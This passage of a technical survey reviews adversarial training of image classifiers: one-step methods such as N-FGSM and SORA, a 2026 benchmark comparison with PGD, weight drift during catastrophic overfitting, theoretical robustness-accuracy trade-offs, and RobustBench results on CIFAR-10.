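where η is a random perturbation. In the one-value example, the slope is 0.1 at δ = 0 and about −1.7 at δ = −0.5. The cosine between them is −1, the worst possible, so the term would push the network away from that loss. If gradients agree throughout the ball, one step is a good approximation to many. But the program has to compute an extra gradient and then differentiate through the gradients to improve their alignment, which uses up most of the saving.

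N-FGSM (de Jorge et al., 2022) avoids that extra computation. It draws the noise from a range wider than the budget, takes one step, and does not clip the result. Training examples may therefore lie outside the ball and at many different distances from the clean image, which makes it harder for the network to specialise in a narrow set of points.

Teymourian and colleagues vary the length of the step instead. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after a step. If the slope falls by half over a step of 0.02, and the loss is roughly quadratic, the loss peaks 0.04 from the starting point, and a longer step would overshoot. SORA uses the estimated distance to the peak as the maximum step for the next batch and picks a random length below it for each brightness value. Training already computes nearly everything SORA needs. On CIFAR-10 the maximum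 stayed at the longest permitted step for almost all of training, but on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it kept changing.

Results for the other methods also varied widely between datasets. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM had 1.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 35.54%. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 15.52% and 18.56%. These comparisons come from SORA's developers, who ran each rival method with one configuration from earlier work. They report that they also searched for better settings, but for PathMNIST they found either none that worked well or only ones that made results much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. If a method needs a new search for every dataset, any comparison with PGD should include the computation used for that search.

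You and Lee left the attack alone and changed the loss. Let $z$ be the network's scores on the clean image, $z'$ its scores on the adversarial image, and $p - e_y$ the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Because cross-entropy is convex in the scores and its curvature is at most 1/2,

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z' - z)^\top (p - e_y) + \tfrac14 \|z' - z\|_2^2$$

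They train on the right-hand side, which penalises any large change in the scores, including changes that did not raise the loss under this attack. They report that this made existing one-step methods more robust without adding much training time.

### The 2026 FastAT benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different networks with different training schedules, so the published scores were hard to compare. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and used each to train the same networks for 100 epochs without extra data. The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. LIET and NuAT are one-step methods with additional terms in the training loss.

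| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

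PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. N-FGSM produced networks about as robust as GradAlign's in roughly a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, another reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds and PGD training took 28,575.

Whether one-step training matches PGD depends on which PGD row we use. Of the 18 one-step methods in the full results, 14 had higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD without averaging, and none had higher accuracy than PGD with averaging. Averaging means that the program keeps a second copy of the weights, which it updates after every batch:

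$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

The copy is an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. In PGD training, averaging added about 1% to the time, raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. Pan and Yao state that they used averaging for every method, yet they list PGD with and without it. If the one-step methods are compared with plain PGD, a gain that may come from averaging is therefore attributed to the one-step attack. The fair comparison is with averaged PGD, which reached 50.49% robust accuracy. NuAT and LIET came within half a point of that in about 40% of PGD's training time.

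Checkpoint selection helps the methods that collapse. After every epoch, the benchmark program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images, and it keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. A network that loses its robustness in epoch 20 can therefore enter the table with its weights from an earlier epoch. This is a legitimate way to train, but the 37.28% for plain FGSM comes from the selected checkpoint rather than the network at the end of 100 epochs.

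A method's instability can also be hidden when only the mean over three runs is reported. Under AutoAttack, FGSM-RS had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, had a mean accuracy of 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Choosing a network by its accuracy under PGD can also yield one that only appears robust. SSAT, another one-step method, had 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 38.33% under AutoAttack.

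Pan and Yao were also among the developers of LIET, one of the two best one-step methods here. The other, NuAT, comes from a different group and scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, so the main result there doesn't depend on LIET. The result depends more on LIET on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT fell to 14.41%, while LIET scored 26.64% and averaged PGD scored 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 19.88% and averaged PGD scored 19.77%, a difference within the variation between runs.

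### Weight drift during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely than one measurement per epoch allows. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM under the benchmark's settings and saved both the current and the averaged weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In the run that Pan describes in detail, these values changed between two consecutive checkpoints:

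| Measurement on the current weights | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

Pan then measured the network along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. On the lines to collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Where the loss is that flat, its gradient is close to zero, so training doesn't push the weights back. The collapsed weights did not have a better training loss either. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 account, in which a robust network and one that makes the attack ineffective can have equally low loss.

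Pan wrote this study alone and was the first author of the benchmark, so the two are not independent evidence. Teymourian and colleagues, a separate group, saw a similar sequence on CIFAR-10. In their FGSM run, the alignment between gradients began to fall at about batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated about 50 batches later. This supports the timing of the collapse but does not test weight averaging.

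Pan proposes measuring PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images after each epoch and replacing the current weights with the averaged ones if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. In healthy runs, accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of a collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

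Pan combined the reset with a loss that penalises differences between the scores on clean and adversarial images. Four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching averaged PGD training, and took 1.05 hours each instead of about 2. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. But the reset triggered in only one of the four runs that included it. Another of these runs had no resets and did not collapse, although the run with the same random seed and no protection did, so something other than the reset must explain that difference. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

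The reset doesn't prevent plain FGSM training from failing, even though Pan measured the drift in that case. The average eventually follows the current weights, and the result was 38.34%, about what the benchmark had reported without a reset. In 4 of the benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average also collapsed, between 6 and 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all 9 runs that Pan could reconstruct. Pan's own method scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above averaged PGD, but no reset occurred in those runs, so the improvement came from the training loss. One unprotected CIFAR-10 run kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images to the end while its accuracy on the test set collapsed, and a reset that depends on the held-out images can't detect such a failure.

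## A constructed dataset in which robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It lowered the accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 by 7.9 points. Better training might remove this loss, or some of it might be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a dataset on which some loss is provably unavoidable. No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it, however large the classifier is and however much data it learns from.

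### One strong feature and many weak ones

The dataset has two equally common classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has $d + 1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, for example 0.95. Each of the others is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d = 0.03$, the sign of any one of these weak features matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

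The average of the weak features also has mean $\eta y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt d = 0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate, so standard training should favor the average.

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ and subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. Their mean changes from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, as if they came from the other class, and the sign of their average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so no budget below 1 can change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

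As in the 2014 argument about linear models, many small changes to the input add up because each shifts the classifier's output in the same direction. But in this dataset the weak features carry information about the label, so a classifier that ignores them loses accuracy.

### The theorem and its proof

A cleverer classifier might try to combine the two kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this can't help much. If $p \ge 0.5$ and $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

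$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs only the attack described above. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature matches the label, and $B$ its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature does not. The clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$, which is at most δ.

Take an input with label +1 and first feature +1, and apply the attack. The weak features now look like those of class −1, so the altered input looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a misleading first feature. The classifier is right about the altered input only when it would be wrong about the clean one. Averaged over both labels, this happens at rate $B$. If the first feature was misleading to begin with, the altered input looks like a clean input of the other class on which all the features agree, and the classifier is right about it at rate $A$. Accuracy under the attack is therefore

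$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)B + pA\Big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The first inequality holds because $p^2/(1-p)$ is at least $1-p$ when $p \ge 0.5$. With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The classifier that uses only the first feature reaches the limit in the top row. Each further point of clean accuracy lowers the limit by 19 points. More training data can't change this, because the theorem concerns the distribution. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible guess from full knowledge of the distribution, is not robust.

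Unlike in this example, researchers normally choose a budget small enough that the correct label stays the same everywhere in the ball. Here, the odds under the data distribution for a typical attacked input are more than three million to one in favour of the wrong class, even if its first feature is right. An observer who knew the distribution perfectly but didn't know about the attack would also choose the wrong label.

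### What training does with weak features

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method matters on this dataset. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$) and $p$ up to 0.975, a linear support vector machine with standard training has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it uses only the first feature, and both accuracies equal $p$. Giving a weak feature the weight $w$ raises a linear classifier's average margin by $w\eta$, but lets the attacker lower the margin by $w\epsilon$, which is at least twice as much. Adversarial training sets this weight to zero because its loss includes both effects, whereas the standard loss includes only the gain.

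By the same reasoning, a robust linear classifier of real images should give no weight to any pixel whose correlation with the label is below about ε. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on 5s and 7s from MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. A classifier given standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, so real data can behave like the constructed example, at least for a linear classifier.

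### TRADES and the choice of a balance

Including unaltered images in each training batch can recover some clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues left half of each CIFAR-10 batch unaltered, at a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a more deliberate way to set the balance. A classifier can fail on an image in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify the image correctly although a decision boundary lies within ε of it. Robust error is therefore the sum of clean error and boundary error:

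$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{boundary}}$$

The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under the strongest attack, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues give their own example in which clean error and robust error conflict. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has no boundary, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

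Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the network's prediction can move when an attacker changes the image, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. With β near zero, the objective is standard training. With a very large β, the network does best by making the same prediction for every image.

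Training alternates between attack and update, as in PGD training, except that the attack maximises the difference between the two predictions. That difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the program adds a little random noise to the image before the first step to give the attack a direction to follow.

To see the effect of β, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 with ten different values. Four of them show the pattern:

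| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, the network loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. When β rises from 0.1 to 1, the network gains about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses, but from 3 to 5 it gains less than half a point. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, going from the lowest β to the highest raised robust accuracy by 4.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25.

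On the wide network design from 2017, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, which fell only to 56.43% with 1,000 attack steps. With β = 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues in the same comparison. The loss may not explain the whole difference, since TRADES also used 10 attack steps in training, compared with 7 in the 2017 run. Either way, some of the accuracy lost by the 2017 network was avoidable.

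### How far apart real classes are

A measured trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can have several causes, and each would call for a different remedy:

- **The data.** The classes may be too close together for the budget, as in the constructed dataset. Only a smaller budget would help.
- **The type of classifier.** A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be too complex for the networks in use.
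- **The amount of data.** The networks may be able to represent a good classifier, but the training set may contain too few examples to identify it.
- **The training method.** The data and the network may both be adequate, but training may still miss the good solution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the first possibility by measuring distances between images. For each image, they found the nearest training image, in ℓ∞ distance, that had a different label. If two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them don't overlap, so a classifier can give each ball its own label. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

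| Dataset | Distance at which two balls touch (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by about 54 brightness levels in at least one value. Changing each image by up to 8 levels could make two images identical only if they differed by no more than 16 levels in every value. The classes in MNIST are also far enough apart that they would not overlap, even with the larger budget of 0.3. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels, but only three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

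They then proved that such separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose every image that could occur in one class is at least $2r$ from every image that could occur in another. A classifier can then give each input the label of the class with the closest member. After a change smaller than $r$, an image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all the others, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off on image data is "not intrinsic". The theorem does not apply to the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because normal distributions extend over all values and its two classes therefore overlap.

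The measurements support this conclusion less than they seem to. The theorem concerns every image that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured distances only in finite datasets, as they acknowledge. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But a sample from the constructed dataset would also contain no close pairs. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, every pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. Yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to that dataset. In high dimensions, random variation alone keeps examples far apart, so large distances between them don't show that a robust and accurate classifier exists.

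Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of datasets, each with a classifier that has 100% robust accuracy. On all of them, a simple linear classifier reaches 100% clean accuracy by relying on one fragile feature. But every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, barely better than guessing between two classes.

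Researchers also often cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, since small perturbations don't change what people see in a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can be as accurate as the best standard networks.

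### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumes that robust classifiers exist and asks whether current classifiers are too simple to be robust. In his first example, each of $n$ features equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The sign of their sum gives almost perfect clean accuracy when $n$ is large. With 100,000 features, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the right direction, but an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can shift it by 50,000.

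Every linear classifier is vulnerable on this dataset, but a slightly more complex classifier can resist the attack by rounding. The original features are all +1 or −1, so rounding each altered feature to the nearer value restores the original. The first layer of the 2017 MNIST network learned a similar step, setting faint pixel values to zero. Rounding doesn't work on the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because its weak features take a continuous range of values, with no gaps between valid values.

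For linear classifiers in this first example that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

$$(\text{adversarial error}) + (\text{clean error})^\gamma \ge 1$$

for some constant γ that does not depend on $n$. As the clean error approaches zero, the adversarial error must approach 100%. Anyone who studied only these classifiers would find a strict trade-off and might wrongly blame the data.

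His second example shows that the extra complexity can be enormous. One feature reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can erase it. The remaining features also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A standard classifier can use the small feature, but a robust one has to compute the function.

Nakkiran's examples prove that limited complexity can cause a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they don't show that it does so for photographs. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained a network with PGD that had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but 43.51% on test images. The network was complex enough to fit the training set robustly, so its main problem was generalising to new images.

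### Too few training examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy to this failure to generalise. They show that in linear regression, adding correct examples can increase the error even when the true function has zero clean and robust error, every training value is exactly right, and the learner could represent the true function.

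Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, $c$), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with value $c$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, $c$), so the first weight is wrong by 1. If we add a second example, the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, $c$). The error in the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now also wrong by 0.5.

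The effect on test error depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the variance is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. The extra example was correct, but the training data still did not fully determine the model, and the learner fit the undetermined part badly. If the training examples span every direction, they determine the model fully, and the harm disappears.

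Raghunathan and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as they used more labelled images, and they suggest it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. With very few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but it fell behind standard training as the training set grew. Both sets of curves stop at the available data, so they don't show what would happen with unlimited data.

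Raghunathan and colleagues examined robust self-training as a remedy. A network trained in the standard way first labels a large set of unlabelled images. The robust network then learns from the original training set and learns to match the new labels on both the added images and altered versions of them. For noiseless linear regression, they proved that this doesn't increase the clean error and achieves the lowest possible robust error. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, with the largest gains at the smallest size.

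The additional images seem to matter more than the change in the loss. When Yang and colleagues ran a version without unlabelled data, clean accuracy at one setting was slightly higher than with PGD training (83.87% against 83.51%) and robust accuracy was slightly lower (41.75% against 43.51%).

Changes to training can also help without more data. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. On SVHN, both accuracies rose. With ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points, so the benefit depends on the loss.

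Adversarial training sometimes fails to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes synthetic data on which robustness at larger perturbation budgets requires combining simple features with more complex ones. Networks adversarially trained at those budgets had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on both clean and altered inputs.

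### How far the decision boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the cost of robustness for classifiers of unlimited complexity. In a two-class problem, they compare the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns to a class with the region that the best robust classifier assigns to it. The Hausdorff distance between them is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, Morris and colleagues proved that

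$$\text{distance} \le \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners} \\ C\epsilon & \text{if it is smooth} \end{cases}$$

The proof assumes, among other things, that the probability densities of the two classes cross cleanly at the boundary. Under these assumptions, halving the budget halves the limit if the boundary is smooth and reduces it by about 29% if the boundary has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10-sized images, halving the budget lowers that earlier limit by about 0.02%.

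The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues present the 2018 example as a conflict among linear classifiers that more flexible ones might avoid. The two results are instead compatible because the new bound describes what happens on a fixed distribution as ε shrinks, while the conflict in the constructed dataset requires ε to be at least 2η.

For real images the bound is too loose to be very useful. In the smooth case, the constant $C$ typically grows in proportion to $d$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and a budget of 8/255, $d\epsilon$ is about 96, but two images can be at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The version for finite training sets requires more than $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with over 6,900 digits. The theorem also limits how far the boundary moves, not how many images change label, and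 a small move can change many labels if many images lie close to the boundary.

### Attempts to narrow the gap in 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, or 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbation on only these images during training barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. For images this easy to attack, training with full-size perturbations thus seems to lower clean accuracy with almost no gain in robustness.

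Their method trains on weaker perturbations of these images and adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, the program makes two randomly varied copies of an image, for example by cropping, then attacks both and blends the results. The term penalizes the network when its prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies. They say the aim is to make the network's internal values change in proportion to the perturbation, which resembles the local linearity that Qin and colleagues trained for in 2019. Wang, Ye and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

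Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning, which changes only about 5% of a network's weights, is also meant to preserve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer ViT-B, it outperformed LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, by 3.04 points in clean accuracy and 2.83 points under PGD-20. On another transformer, Swin-B, it gained 3.35 points under AutoAttack with similar clean accuracy. LoRA also restricts which weights can change, so these gains don't measure how much of the accuracy lost in full adversarial training sparse fine-tuning recovers.

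The explanation for these gains is that robustness depends on a small set of weights, so training can leave the rest unchanged. To test this, the developers took an adversarially trained ViT-B and zeroed the 5% of weights with the largest adversarial gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, compared with 39.48% when they zeroed a random 5%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%. The selected weights therefore matter for ordinary classification too, so changing only those weights can still affect both clean and robust accuracy.

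## What robust image classifiers give up in accuracy

Theory does not determine how much clean accuracy a robust network must lose on real photographs, so the loss has to be measured. The RobustBench leaderboard has the longest series of comparable measurements.

### CIFAR-10 scores from 2018 to 2024

The table shows leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. If another attack has lowered a model's robust accuracy below its AutoAttack score, the table gives the lower figure.

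| Year | Main change | Clean | Robust | Weights (about) | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 46 million | none |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% | 46 million | none |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% | 37 million | real |
| 2020 | Larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% | 267 million | real |
| 2021 | New data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% | 267 million | real |
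| 2023 | Better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Sizes chosen by scaling laws | 93.68% | 73.71% | 365 million | 300 million synthetic |

All seven models are WideResNets, residual networks with extra channels in each layer. The one with 267 million weights is WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times as many channels as the basic design.

Over this period, robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points and clean accuracy by 6.5. Larger networks and more images improved both. For a given network and training set, a developer can still trade one for the other, as the TRADES experiments showed.

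*VanillaBench* names a different leader, a network called MeanSparse with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse takes a finished network and suppresses small deviations of its internal values from their averages. The 75.28% is an AutoAttack score. RobustBench has since lowered it to 73.10%, after an attack that replaced the new operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, the same technique that broke thermometer encoding. The same thing happened on two other networks:

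| Underlying network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared. Similarly, a 2021 network that ended in a differential-equation layer scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but only 64.20% once the evaluators added adversarial examples transferred from the network it started from.

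First place on RobustBench belongs to the network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024. The list is incomplete, so better models may exist elsewhere. For example, *VanillaBench* gives the top ImageNet model's robust accuracy as 62.12%, but a billion-weight transformer that Wang, Li and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 71.0% at the same perturbation budget.

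### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2018 to expect that data would limit robustness. In their main example, an input has $d$ values and its label $y$ is +1 or −1:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is a hidden pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1, $g$ is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A simple learner multiplies each of its $n$ training examples by the label and takes the average. This gives the weights

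$$w = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, g'$$

where $g'$ is again random noise. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of $w^\top x$.

Suppose $d$ is one million, σ is 10, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the learner has seen one example. The score of a new input then has a mean of one million in the correct direction and a standard deviation of about 100,000. One example is therefore enough for almost perfect clean accuracy, even though the weights are mostly noise.

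An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and noise in the weights does not cancel out in this sum. After one training example, the average weight has magnitude 8 instead of 1, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker can lower the score by two million, which reverses the answer. After 16 examples, the average magnitude is about 2.15 and the attacker can lower the score by only about 540,000, so the answer stays correct.

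More generally, one example is enough for clean accuracy until the noise exceeds a constant multiple of $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, this learner needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, so no other algorithm can do much better. The learner can represent a robust classifier for this problem, but finding it takes more data than clean accuracy requires.

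The theorem models images as a fixed pattern plus noise. Photographs don't fit that model, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. It is still consistent with what happens in training, where the PGD-trained network that Yang and colleagues examined was far more robust on its training images than on test images.

### Robust overfitting

That gap widens if training goes on too long. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declined, while it kept improving on training images. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects networks trained with many-step PGD.

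"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" proposed stopping training near the peak in robust accuracy, using held-out images to find it. The paper reported that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improvements that newer methods had claimed. On RobustBench, its network has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES on both. That network is also twice as wide as the TRADES network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping.

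Early stopping limits the damage but adds no information about images. The larger gains came from giving the network more of them.

### Unlabelled and synthetic images

In robust self-training, a standard network labels the additional images, so people don't have to. Carmon and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in Schmidt's example, the method requires only as many labelled examples as are needed for clean accuracy, and the rest can be unlabelled.

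The best like-for-like comparison is between two WideResNet-70-16 networks from one 2020 study. The one trained without added images had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, while the one trained with them had 91.10% and 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, added images raised the same design's clean accuracy from 60.86% to 69.15% and its robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the top five CIFAR-10 entries at the time with external data and the top five without it. The first five were all above 59% robust accuracy, and the other five were all below 58%.

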